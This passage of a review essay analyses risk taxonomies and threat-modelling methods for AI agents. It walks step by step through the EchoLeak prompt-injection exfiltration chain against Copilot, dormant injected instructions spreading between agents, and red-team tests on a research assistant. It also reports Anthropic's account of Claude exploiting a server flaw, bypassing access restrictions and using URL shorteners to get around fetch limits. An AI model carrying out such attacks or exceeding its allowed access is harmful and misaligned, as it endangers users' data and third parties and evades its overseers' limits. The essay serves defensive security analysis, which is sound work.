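Logs are most useful after something has gone wrong. All six agents that Kim and colleagues examined kept records of their actions, but none automatically searched those records for suspicious patterns. A log that nobody reads can help an investigator trace a payment later, but it can't stop the payment from going through. Recovery is more valuable, but only for actions that someone can undo.

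### How developers choose controls

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, studied what developers do in practice. They interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all of whom had dealt with risks in agents for users. Each interview lasted about an hour. The developers drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the controls for each. The researchers found five strategies, and the numbers show how many developers mentioned each method:

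- **Constraining the agent:** fixed steps or responses (15), fewer or narrower tools (8), human confirmation (7) and easier goals (5)
- **Reducing errors:** checking results (14), letting the agent retry or correct itself (5) and time limits (3)
- **Securing data and tools:** filtering what goes in and out (11) and access control (9)
- **Preventing misunderstandings with users:** showing sources and steps (13) and helping users state their goals (6)
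- **Ordinary good practice:** testing, backups and monitoring (14), and choosing better models and data (9)

Many of these controls remove the autonomy, freedom to adapt, range of tools and open-ended goals that make the system an agent. One developer had replaced an adaptive agent with a predefined workflow, which is no longer an agent by Anthropic's definition. Another said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

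Lee and colleagues present this as a tension between capability and control. The tension is real for tasks whose steps nobody can know in advance, such as finding out why a computer system has failed. But a task with the same five steps every time doesn't need an agent, so following least agency and using a workflow from the start is just good design.

Seventeen developers worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because those controls also relied on language models. One described a model-based check as "another point of failure". The sample came from one company and included only people with experience of these risks, so the numbers don't measure how common each method is elsewhere. The study also doesn't record whether the methods developers tried worked.

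### Who is responsible for each control

Fifteen of the developers said they had little control over risks in parts that other teams had built. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI companies, divides the work among everyone involved:

- **Developers** of the underlying models anticipate how people will use them, and work on defences against injection and poisoned memory.
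- **Deployers**, who offer agents to users, provide sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and logs.
- **Tool providers** supply the tools, and the software around the model that manages its memory and steps.
- **Third parties**, such as shops and websites, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.
- **Users** decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant or withdraw.

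This division is sensible because the company that trained a model can't know which inbox a customer will connect to it. However, the brief defines tool providers without giving them any particular duty, which is a serious omission given how many attacks arrive through tools. The developers in Lee and colleagues' study had met the same problem. One team's agent depended on a tool with a known vulnerability, and the team that owned the tool didn't prioritize fixing it.

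The brief also recommends that an agent for risky work lack at least one part of Willison's lethal trifecta. For example, the assistant might read strangers' emails and private files but send messages only to approved recipients. A deployer can apply this rule without buying anything or measuring a filter's accuracy.

### The evidence behind the lists

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) compiled a database of 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks for AI in general. Seven frameworks explicitly named the risks that each mitigation addresses, two implied them, and four did not connect mitigations to risks. The database records only each mitigation's name and description, with no field for evidence that it works.

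The agent taxonomies have a similar weakness. Google links three controls (user approval, limited permissions and logging) to particular risks and makes those who build applications on AI models responsible for all three, but it gives no measurements. Kim and colleagues cite research on each family and discuss its limits, but their table lists input guardrails as covering R1 without indicating whether a good one stops half of attacks or nearly all of them. A reader could easily assume that a listed defence removes a risk when it may only reduce it.

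Better evidence exists, but it goes out of date quickly. In *The Devil is in the Context*, selected older test cases produced no successful attacks in any configuration, even with no defence, because the underlying model had improved. Citing those cases as proof of a filter's quality would wrongly credit the filter for the model's improvement. A useful taxonomy entry for a probabilistic control would give the model, the date, the attack rate with and without the control, whether the attackers could adapt, and how much ordinary work the control blocked.

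A deterministic control protects a system only when certain conditions hold, so the evidence for it should identify those conditions rather than report an average. Zhou and Zhang come closest to providing such evidence. For each mechanism they survey, they name what its guarantee depends on. For example, information flow control needs accurate labels, and a sandbox needs a monitor that covers every route out. An organisation can check those conditions in its own system before relying on the guarantee.

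## What lists of interface risks leave out

Missing entries are the easiest omissions to measure. A researcher can list many threats and check how much guidance each framework gives on each one. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) does this for systems in which several agents work together, scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats in nine categories. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. A threat counts as covered if the framework scores at least 2 on it.

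OWASP's guidance for agents, counted as one framework, has the highest coverage, at 65.3%. However, it has direct mitigations for only 28 threats, or 14.5%. Its guidance is moderate for about half of the threats and minimal for the remaining third. The US Defense Innovation Unit's responsible-AI guidelines have the lowest coverage, at 6.2%.

Non-determinism and data leakage have the lowest average scores across the 16 frameworks, at 1.23 and 1.34 respectively. Non-determinism means that an agent may take different steps when given the same task twice, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee that it will pass again. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low score to most frameworks assuming that software is predictable. The data leakage category includes some specialised channels, such as the memory of graphics chips, which general guidance is unlikely to cover.

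### How far to trust the scores

The threats came mostly from a generative AI model. Nguyen and colleagues wrote an 86-chapter description of agent systems and prompted the model to look for threats to each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI then reviewed them, and the team revised or removed the weak ones. The team warns that the threats are plausible rather than confirmed. In their account of the method, they don't say who assigned the 3,088 scores or whether a second person would have agreed with them.

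Every threat counts equally, so the totals depend on how finely the list divides each subject. Injection has seven entries, while data leakage, non-determinism and the exploitation of trust have 34 each. A framework with perfect guidance on injection and nothing else would score under 4%. Five threats aren't covered by any framework, but three concern specialised planning algorithms that an agent like the office assistant wouldn't need. Another is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a leftover category that is too vague to mitigate directly.

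The scale also makes it easy for general advice to score well. A 2023 framework from the EU's cybersecurity agency covers 50.8% of the threats, compared with 44.0% for Google's guidance written specifically for agents. Yet Nguyen and colleagues report that the European framework contains nothing on prompt injection or the security of approvals. Its score comes from ordinary controls, such as access management and logging, that help a little with many threats.

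The paper's abstract also states that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. This contradicts the main result. If OWASP covered no more than half of each category, it couldn't cover 65.3% of the whole list. The category scores show the same error. OWASP averages 2.16 on identity and provenance, and a covered threat can add at most two points to the minimum score of 1, so:

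share covered ≥ (2.16 − 1) ÷ 2 = 58%

The abstract may have been meant to describe the average across all 16 frameworks, which is below 1.6 in every category. That is a different finding, because weak frameworks can pull down the average even when one framework covers a category well.

### Moving the threshold

A ranking by coverage also depends on the score that counts as covered. This table shows three invented frameworks, each scored against ten threats:

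| Framework | Threats scored 3 | Threats scored 2 | Threats scored 1 | Average | Coverage at 2 or more | Coverage at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 | 40% | 40% |
| B | 0 | 8 | 2 | 1.8 | 80% | 0% |
| C | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.8 | 60% | 20% |

B ranks first at the lower threshold and last at the higher one, and the averages are all the same. B would suit an organisation that wants a policy that touches on most subjects. An engineer looking for specific controls would be better served by A, because B has none.

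The real results also change with the threshold. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, ranks fourth at the lower threshold, with 52.8%, and second at the higher one, with 9.8%. It overtakes a toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office, which falls from 62.2% to 4.7%, and the agent framework ATFAA-SHIELD, which falls from 62.2% to 3.1%. OWASP ranks first at both thresholds. Nguyen and colleagues attribute ATLAS's high scores to its catalogue of techniques, so some scores of 3 may reflect a precise description of an attack rather than a way to stop it.

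### Comparisons by the makers of taxonomies

Other comparisons come from organisations presenting their own taxonomies. Shen and colleagues judge that both of OWASP's top-ten lists partially cover MCP threats and that NIST's general AI risk management framework doesn't cover them. They argue that no single entry in any earlier framework adequately describes either the GitHub demonstration or the flaw in mcp-remote. This is true of the GitHub case, but their own taxonomy, MCP-38, has the same limitation, since they use that case as evidence for three kinds of threat: indirect prompt injection, harmful chains of tools and leaks through tool output.

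*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates frameworks on seven points, including supply chains and harmful content. Cisco's own framework is the only one that gets "Yes" on all seven. The report gives MITRE ATLAS a "No" for systems with multiple agents and tools, but Nguyen and colleagues rank it first of 16 for threats that exploit trust between agents. The two teams may have looked at different versions of ATLAS, but they probably also used different standards for what counts as covering a subject.

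In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) compared their auditing company's taxonomy with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. The taxonomy's privacy category has a close match in 12 of them, but its agent category has one in only five. The EU AI Act matches the agent category loosely, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't match it at all. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say this is because lawmakers and standards bodies finished every binding framework before agents were in wide use or while they were spreading. They conclude that an audit of an agent against the EU AI Act or the ISO standard alone will be incomplete.

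The gap is real but easy to overstate. The EU AI Act closely matches the Eticas security category, where Galdon Clavell and colleagues also place several of OWASP's agent risks. A law can therefore apply to a poisoned tool without mentioning agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that close matches exist only in frameworks from 2025 or later, but their table includes one in AIR 2024, a taxonomy drawn from regulations and company policies.

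### How EchoLeak crossed several interfaces

A complete list of risks could still leave out how the risks connect. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, depended on such connections. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct how an outsider could have stolen a company's data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before it became public. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

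The table follows the data from the incoming email to the attacker's server. Reddy and Gujral took the categories from OWASP's 2023 list for language-model applications, and some of the names have since changed.

| Step | Interface | What happens | OWASP category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsider to mailbox | An email with instructions worded as ordinary business text gets past a filter for injected prompts | Prompt injection |
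| 2 | Mailbox and files to Copilot | The employee asks about work, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal material | Excessive agency |
| 3 | Copilot to chat window | The answer contains a link with private data in its address, in a format that the link filter misses | Insecure output handling |
| 4 | Chat window to internet | The window tries to load an image from that address automatically | Sensitive information disclosure |
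| 5 | Approved service to attacker's server | The window can contact only approved sites, so the request goes through an approved Microsoft service, which fetches the attacker's address | Insecure output handling; sensitive information disclosure |

The email also told Copilot not to mention it. Reddy and Gujral classify this as a fifth category, overreliance. The employee would have seen an answer with what looked like a broken image.

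Two filters failed in this attack. The other components worked as intended: the mailbox accepted a message from a stranger, the search found relevant text, the chat window displayed an image, and the Microsoft service fetched a web address. A tester who checked each function separately might have found nothing wrong, but together the functions supplied all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

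How a team classifies an attack affects what it fixes. A team that files EchoLeak under prompt injection will probably improve the first filter, while one that files it under output handling will remove more kinds of links. Either change could have stopped this version, but Copilot would still have read strangers' emails together with internal files. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping these sources apart, although they accept that Copilot would then miss some useful information.

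Kim and colleagues describe EchoLeak as a sequence of three risks: exposure through untrusted interfaces, unconstrained data flow and a privacy leak. They don't include their own category for following the wrong instructions, although Copilot followed the attacker's instructions. OWASP's agentic top ten classifies EchoLeak as goal hijack, which covers that step but not the route the data took.

### How risks increase one another

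Kim and colleagues' taxonomy connects its categories more than most do. In their account, untrusted interfaces give attackers ways to reach the model, faults in the model lead it to act on what it reads, and the agent's access and powers determine how much harm those actions do. Different design choices affect each stage. Outside data, memory and third-party tools give attackers more ways in. Freedom to plan makes the model's faults matter more. Access to private data, the power to change things and a richer user interface increase the possible harm.

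Risks that follow one another in this way multiply rather than add. Kim and colleagues give no figures, but an invented example shows the effect. Suppose the office assistant reads ten attack emails a month, follows 1% of them and loses £500 each time:

10 × 1% × £500 = £50 a month

The company then makes three changes. It connects a second inbox, which doubles the number of attack emails. It lets the assistant choose more of its own steps, which doubles the chance that it follows one. It also doubles the payment limit, and with it the loss. Each change alone would raise the expected loss to £100. Together, they raise it to:

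20 × 2% × £1,000 = £400 a month

If three teams reviewed one change each, every team would report an increase of £50. A manager who added these increases to the original £50 would expect a total of £200. The actual total would be £400, even though none of the reviews contains a mistake.

The stages can also form a loop. Kim and colleagues note that a compromised agent may write false knowledge or malicious instructions into its own memory. The result of one attack then becomes the entry point for the next.

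### Counting the routes through a small system

The number of connections grows much faster than the number of interfaces. Suppose the office assistant takes in text from three sources that strangers can influence: emails, shared documents and web pages. It has four tools for reading private information: the budget, the contact list, the contracts folder and the calendar. It can send information out in three ways: by email, in a web request or in a payment reference. A leak needs one of each, so the number of routes is:

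3 × 4 × 3 = 36

The assistant's three sources, four reading tools and three ways to send would make ten entries in a list of interfaces, but they form 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 routes. Adding one more of each would raise the list to 13 entries and the number of routes to 80. The figure of 36 is an undercount, because the assistant might combine information from several tools before sending it. Four reading tools can form 15 combinations, which gives 3 × 15 × 3 = 135 routes.

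Many of these routes will be harmless. If the calendar contains only public events, for example, nine of the 36 don't matter. Designers also don't need a separate defence for each route, because a reliable check on each of the three ways to send information would cover all 36, and all 135.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, applies the same reasoning to a larger danger, a hidden instruction that lies dormant in many agents until a later message activates it. The instruction could be in a model when developers release it, enter an agent's memory or plugins afterwards, or pass from one agent to another. Scanning the model before release blocks only the first route, so Matsuoka looks for cut sets, which are groups of controls that together block every route. Matsuoka considers an independent check on what agents may do and backups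 that agents can't alter to be among the most reliable controls.

To use a route count to decide where to put controls, designers have to know how their own system is connected. They can learn from a published taxonomy that reading tools and sending tools are dangerous together, but not that their payment service accepts free text in the reference field.

### Unintended actions without an attacker

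Harmful combinations also occur when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that Claude took during the company's tests and internal work:

- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
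- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used URL shorteners, services that replace a web address with a shorter one, to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

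Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organisations, so outsiders can't fully reconstruct the cases. Two of the four still resemble EchoLeak in how ordinary parts combined. A web form accepts submissions, and may have no mechanism for separating tests from genuine ones. A URL shortener forwards visitors to another address, which is harmless until an agent's fetch tool relies on limits that forwarding can bypass. The server case is different because the software had a flaw that its owner could fix.

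These cases are hard to place in a list of attacks. MCP-38 considers only adversaries, and these cases involved none. They could go under tool misuse or rogue agents in OWASP's agentic top ten, but either label would record only that the agent did something wrong, not that the form was live or that the limits on the fetch tool could be bypassed.

### Likelihood

A taxonomy entry usually establishes that something can happen, not how often it does. MCP-38, for example, keeps a threat if someone has carried it out once, even in a laboratory. Published research gives little information about frequency. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers relevant to the security of agents that can be extended with outside tools. They included 11 on attacks, 12 on defences and 10 on benchmarks, but only three audits and two on operations. Researchers have studied what attackers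 can do in tests far more than what happens in organisations that use agents every day.

The likelihood of an attack with several steps is even harder to judge. Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step separately and warns that demonstrating the steps individually does not demonstrate the full attack. Researchers have shown each part of the dormant-instruction scenario, but Matsuoka found no public record up to August 2026 of anyone completing the whole sequence.

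If an attack has five steps and each independently succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts on the same system are rarely independent, since a filter that blocks one email will probably block a similar one. The true chance of at least one success could therefore be anywhere between 33% and 98%, and a list of the five steps doesn't provide enough information to narrow that range.

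### Severity in context

The severity of a risk depends on circumstances that its name doesn't specify. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate this with published test results for GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023. The test measured how often the model revealed email addresses in its context. It never did so when asked directly, but it did 51% of the time when given one example of such a disclosure and 84% of the time when given three. These results score 1, 4 and 5 on the Eticas severity scale, which runs from 0 to 5, although all three are classed as the same risk, "PII leakage" (the leakage of personally identifiable information).

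Eticas also applies different thresholds to different forms of the same risk. The highest severity starts at a rate of 60% when a model reveals personal data that the user supplied, but at 30% when it reveals data memorised in training, because the user has no way of knowing about that exposure. These thresholds are the company's own first attempt, and other auditors could reasonably set different ones.

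Experts can disagree about the severity of even a well-documented flaw. Matsuoka reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Neither rating could reflect what a particular company kept in its mailboxes. The worst leak might be a price list at a catering firm, but thousands of patients' records at a hospital.

### Shared causes

Lists describe failures one at a time, but many agents rely on the same models, plugins and services, so they can fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent that has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will have one each year. If they all come from one shared plugin, most years will have no failures, but about once a century all 1,000 agents will fail at once. The average number of failures per year is the same, but a recovery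 firm that can help ten customers a year would be unable to help most of the 1,000.

Matsuoka points out that if an agent's credentials give it control over both the original data and the backups, the same mistake or attack can destroy both. A restored backup may also contain the malicious instruction that caused the damage.

Connections between groups of agents can keep a malicious instruction spreading even if it would die out within each group. Suppose each compromised office agent passes the instruction to an average of 0.5 other office agents, and coding agents do the same among themselves. Within either group alone, the instruction dies out. But if each compromised agent also passes it to an average of 0.6 agents in the other group, it reaches 1.1 agents in total and the instruction keeps spreading. In Matsuoka's example, which also has two groups, the corresponding figure is 1.092,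 and it falls to 0.381 with controls that isolate agents and limit what they store. Both examples use assumed numbers, so they show only that such spread is possible.

### Bystanders

An agent often affects people who don't use it. The budget that the office assistant reads may list the salaries of colleagues who have never used the assistant. In the cases Anthropic reported, the agencies that ran the websites had to deal with an agent working for someone else. These people have no approval screen and may not know an agent is involved.

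An inventory of interfaces tends to miss bystanders, such as a colleague whose salary is in a file the agent reads, because they exchange nothing with the agent. Taxonomies that also sort risks by their consequences, such as *AgentDoG*, do better, but someone still has to identify the bystanders in each system.

### Effects over time

A cause and its effect can be months apart. If the office assistant saves a false account number for the caterer in January and uses it in June, the June log will show a normal lookup followed by a normal payment. An investigator would have to go back five months to find the email that caused the loss. Matsuoka notes that the person who planted a dormant instruction may not be the person who later activates it.

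Chen, Wang and colleagues have a category for harm that builds up from harmless actions, which they call "side-effect amplification", and another for governance failures, such as permissions that nobody withdraws and policies that drift. They found that research is weak on withdrawing permissions and on the integrity of long-term memory, so organisations that recognise these problems will find few tested remedies.

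### Lists as prompts for threat modelling

Supporters of taxonomies can fairly reply that nobody should expect a list to do all this. Chang and colleagues present Cisco's framework partly as an aid to threat modelling and to testing with simulated attacks. In their example, a company worried about tampering with its agents' messages starts from the entry on compromised communications, then considers its business priorities, risk tolerance, industry, legal duties and system design. Those considerations would supply much of the missing context.

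Several taxonomies also have entries for harm that spreads or builds up, such as OWASP's cascading failures, MCP-38's chains of individually harmless tools and Eticas's group of risks for networks of agents. Chen, Wang and colleagues say that their nine kinds of failure can overlap, and describe how a compromised plugin might lead to an injected instruction and then to unauthorised access.

The reply is right about how people should use taxonomies, but their makers sometimes claim more for them. Chang and colleagues say their framework can classify "the full range of AI risks". Coverage scores add to the problem because they encourage buyers to compare frameworks by the number of subjects they mention. An organisation that has worked through every entry in a high-coverage framework could easily believe its analysis is complete.

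An entry for cascading failures also doesn't show where a cascade might start. Cisco's framework assigns each of its 40 attack techniques to one objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique may serve several objectives or be one step in a longer attack. The threat modelling team has to work out those links. With EchoLeak, a list could have prompted Microsoft's engineers to consider both prompt injection and data leaks. To connect the two, they also needed to know that the chat window loaded images automatically and that an approved service would fetch outside addresses.

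## Analysing the whole system for hazards

Engineers who design aircraft and power plants also have to find dangerous connections between parts that each work as intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. No part of any car had failed, but the ferry's movement triggered the device during the crossing. Nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

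With older methods of hazard analysis, analysts mostly look for parts or steps that might fail and combine the probabilities of those failures. With System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas developed, they look instead for ways that the control keeping a system out of dangerous states could go wrong.

### STPA on the calendar agent

The calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues describe is small enough to show the whole method. After each change to a user's calendar, it looks for clashes and resolves them. Its three tools list events, update an event and send an email. In the medical appointment example, the clashing work meeting is with a colleague called Bob. Their paper shortens standard STPA, so the hazards, control structure, unsafe actions and scenarios here are illustrations that follow the handbook.

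The analyst starts by identifying losses. For the user, who is a direct stakeholder, one loss is the leakage of private information. The other people at the meeting are indirect stakeholders who value timely news, so another loss is a delay in hearing about a change. The analyst describes both losses without naming a cause, because naming one this early could mean overlooking others.

Next come the hazards. Each has to be a state that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances and that the designer can influence. "Bob reads about the appointment" doesn't qualify, since nobody can control what Bob reads. Two that do are:

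- **H1:** a message contains details that its recipient isn't entitled to see.
- **H2:** the calendar and the attendees' information about it disagree.

Turning each hazard around gives a constraint. For H1, no message may contain details that its recipient isn't entitled to see.

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
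|---|---|---|---|
| User | Agent | Change an event; accept or refuse a new time | A proposed time; the updated calendar |
| Agent | Calendar service | List events; update an event | Event details; success or an error |
| Agent | Email service | Send an email | Success or an error |

Leveson and Thomas note that the drawing alone can expose a flaw. Here it shows that the user never sees a draft of the email, so accepting the new time gives the user no control over what Bob learns.

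Each command can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to the command to notify attendees, treating the whole set of emails as one action:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody | H2 |
| The controller gives it | The email explains the move by naming the appointment | H1 |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent announces three o'clock before the calendar accepts the change | H2 |
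| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent emails two of five attendees and stops | H2 |

According to the handbook, these four categories are provably complete, so every unsafe command fits one of them, though an analyst may still miss some examples. The handbook also tells analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail.

For each unsafe command, the analyst writes scenarios that explain how it could happen. The agent might name the appointment because it wrongly assumes that Bob can see the whole calendar, because the calendar service returned every detail without marking any as private, or because it followed a planted instruction to summarise the day. Other scenarios cover correct commands that are not carried out properly. The agent might ask the calendar service to move the meeting, get an error, and email everyone the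 new time anyway.

Each scenario leads to a more specific constraint. For instance, the calendar service must mark private details, and the agent must not announce a change until the service confirms it.

### From requirements to enforceable rules

Doshi and colleagues go directly from the losses to behaviour that could cause them, decide which losses matter enough to address, and write requirements. They don't present a control structure, work through the four kinds of unsafe command or write scenarios for each. In exchange, they take the last step further than the handbook does, by turning two requirements into specifications that software can check:

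| Subject | Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Notification emails contain only essential event details, and nothing private unless the user explicitly authorises it | Event details are private to non-attendees, as is anything derived from them. Each email must exclude data private to its recipient |
| Notice | After updating an event, the agent promptly tells all the other attendees | Each call to update an event must be directly followed by one email to every attendee |

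The privacy specification is a rule about information flow. Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so Bob's email must not include the appointment's title, but it can include the details of the work meeting. The notice specification is a temporal rule, which governs the order of events.

Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply one of four tiers of enforcement:

- **Blocklist:** deny the action, such as sending private data by email.
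- **Mustlist:** require an action, such as emailing each attendee after an update.
- **Allowlist:** let a safe action go ahead without asking, such as the first notice to each attendee.
- **Confirmation:** ask the user, for example when an email might need to include something private.

To apply these rules, the software needs information about which data is private and which tools send data out. MCP's existing hints are optional, so Doshi and colleagues propose required labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its output. A label can also be "unsure", which could trigger a request for confirmation. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but labels from outside suppliers would need certification or some other check.

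The two specifications can conflict. One conservative policy in the paper forbids the agent from sending any email after it has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, and once it moves the meeting, the notice rule requires an email, so it would have no permitted next step. The paper also suggests hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which would avoid the problem.

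Another flaw in the notice specification, which the skipped steps would probably have exposed, is that it applies even when a call to update an event fails. If the calendar service rejects the change, the rule still requires an email to every attendee, and an agent that assumes the update worked will announce a meeting time that isn't in the calendar. The rule should apply only after a successful update.

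### What the Alloy model checked

Doshi and colleagues tested their approach in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Their model contains the agent's steps, its tools and the messages between them, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. They defined hazards as conditions that are true or false at each point, such as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. A program then searched for sequences of steps that made a hazard true.

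Without the rules, the search quickly found leaks, including private data in an outgoing email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants. That the agent could still do these tasks matters because a rule that blocked every email would also prevent every leak.

The search covers only sequences up to a fixed length, so it can't exclude a leak that needs more steps. It also assumes the labels are correct. If a calendar service labels the medical appointment as public, the rules allow an email that reveals it. The policy engine that would enforce the rules on a running agent was still future work, so the result applies only to the design. Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to narrow agents because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that might do anything.

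Later work by some of the same researchers gives better evidence that such rules are practical. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined requirements for customer-service agents, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. The researchers judged that fixed checks in software could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. Simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the person cancelling it, were enough for 88 of the 93. The other five needed temporal rules or information flow control, the two more demanding kinds that the calendar agent uses.

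When the requirements were only in the prompt, agents violated enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Fixed checks eliminated a large class of these violations. Agents still completed at least as many tasks as before, possibly because a blocked call gives the agent a clear error, so it can try something else. The remaining requirements included using a neutral tone and not inventing information, which a fixed check can't judge.

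### Earlier and later uses of STPA for AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, had already adapted STPA to AI in a guideline called PHASE. They weren't the first, since *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) had surveyed the field and proposed its own version. They developed PHASE through three case studies:

- a linear regression model in the Netherlands that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies
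- a reinforcement-learning system in Canada, still in development, that sets insulin doses without a person in the loop
- text-to-image models that artists use to plan videos

The basic steps still applied, but each needed some adjustment. Losses had to include social harms, such as a loss of creativity or diversity in the artists' work. The researchers drew system boundaries around the process of building and using a model, because developers control the data and design but not exactly what the model learns. They also added scenarios in which retraining, an update or a new use changes a system's capabilities faster than its safeguards change.

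Their most useful point for agents is that control can shift from people to the system. The sepsis model advises doctors, but if a hospital requires doctors to use its warnings, the model partly controls them. Something similar can happen when a user accepts nearly every time slot the calendar agent proposes. In practice the agent then decides, even though the diagram still shows the user at the top.

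None of the three cases involves a language model that chooses among tools, so PHASE provides only indirect evidence about agents. Much of the later work concerns the most advanced AI systems in general. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published outline of a safety case and finds causes of hazards that a less structured analysis might miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) use the method to study how people could lose control of AI. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts its steps to systems trained by reinforcement learning.

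### MATRA and the booking platform

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, describe a method that does, at least roughly. It has four stages:

1. The analyst maps how data moves through the system and lists the assets that need protection.
2. The people responsible for the system rate the harm if each asset loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability.
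3. For each serious harm, the analyst draws an attack tree, which breaks it down into the objectives an attacker must achieve and the routes to each objective.
4. The analyst rates each route's likelihood as low, moderate or high, and combines it with the harm.

An attacker will choose the easiest route to each objective but has to achieve them all. The likelihood of the whole attack is therefore:

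likelihood = the lowest, across objectives, of the highest-rated route to each

The researchers applied this to OpenClaw in an invented but realistic setting. A developer runs a booking platform alone and uses the agent to answer customers' emails, query the live database and run commands, sending it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The analysis identified nine harmful scenarios, eight of them with a high impact.

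In one scenario, a malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions to steal other customers' records. The attacker has to manipulate the model and get the data out, and both are highly likely in the default setup. With levels numbered from 1 to 3, the risk is 3 × 3 = 9, the maximum.

Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access leaves the score at 9, because the email and Telegram tools run outside the sandbox. The agent can still email the data or put it in the address of an image that Telegram loads automatically. Restricting who the agent can email and removing links from its output blocks both routes and lowers the score to 1 × 3 = 3. The chance that an attacker manipulates the model stays high throughout, because the agent's job includes reading customers' emails.

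Another scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent writes a database command that omits the word "unpaid". Paid bookings disappear too, and the platform starts sending refunds. The researchers score this risk at 6, or 3 if the agent can only read the database. But a read-only agent can't make the cancellations the developer asked for. Their other suggestion, having a person review each change before it becomes final, fits this task better.

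The scores are expert judgements, and small choices affect them. The impact table rates accidental damage to the database as moderate, which would give the accident a score of 4. It scores 6 because, under MATRA's rules, a scenario takes the highest rating from any source, including attackers. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may underestimate risk when several moderately likely routes interact.

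### Probing a running research assistant

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces some of this judgement with measurement. The framework, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, places an attacker, a defender and an evaluator inside the agent's workflow. The paper leaves another part of the framework, an agent that oversees the whole system, for future work.

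Ghosh and colleagues tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a final report. They inserted malicious text as if the search had returned it, then scored its effect after each of three stages, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a completely successful attack. In an ordinary test, someone would plant a malicious document and check the report. If the report were unaffected, the tester wouldn't know whether a later stage had resisted the attack or the search had never found the document.

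The tests covered 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each, and each attack was run five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. Attacks in retrieved material weakened from an average score of 0.38 after the first stage to 0.17 in the final report. Harmful requests from the user did not weaken, with scores of 0.42 and 0.44 at the same points. A designer could conclude that the later stages give some protection against attacks in retrieved material but none against harmful requests from users.

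The paper overstates that protection. It reports that the two later stages reduced the risk from retrieved material by 68% and 65%, but those figures appear to be the shares that remained:

0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 = 0.17

Each stage therefore removed only about a third of the risk.

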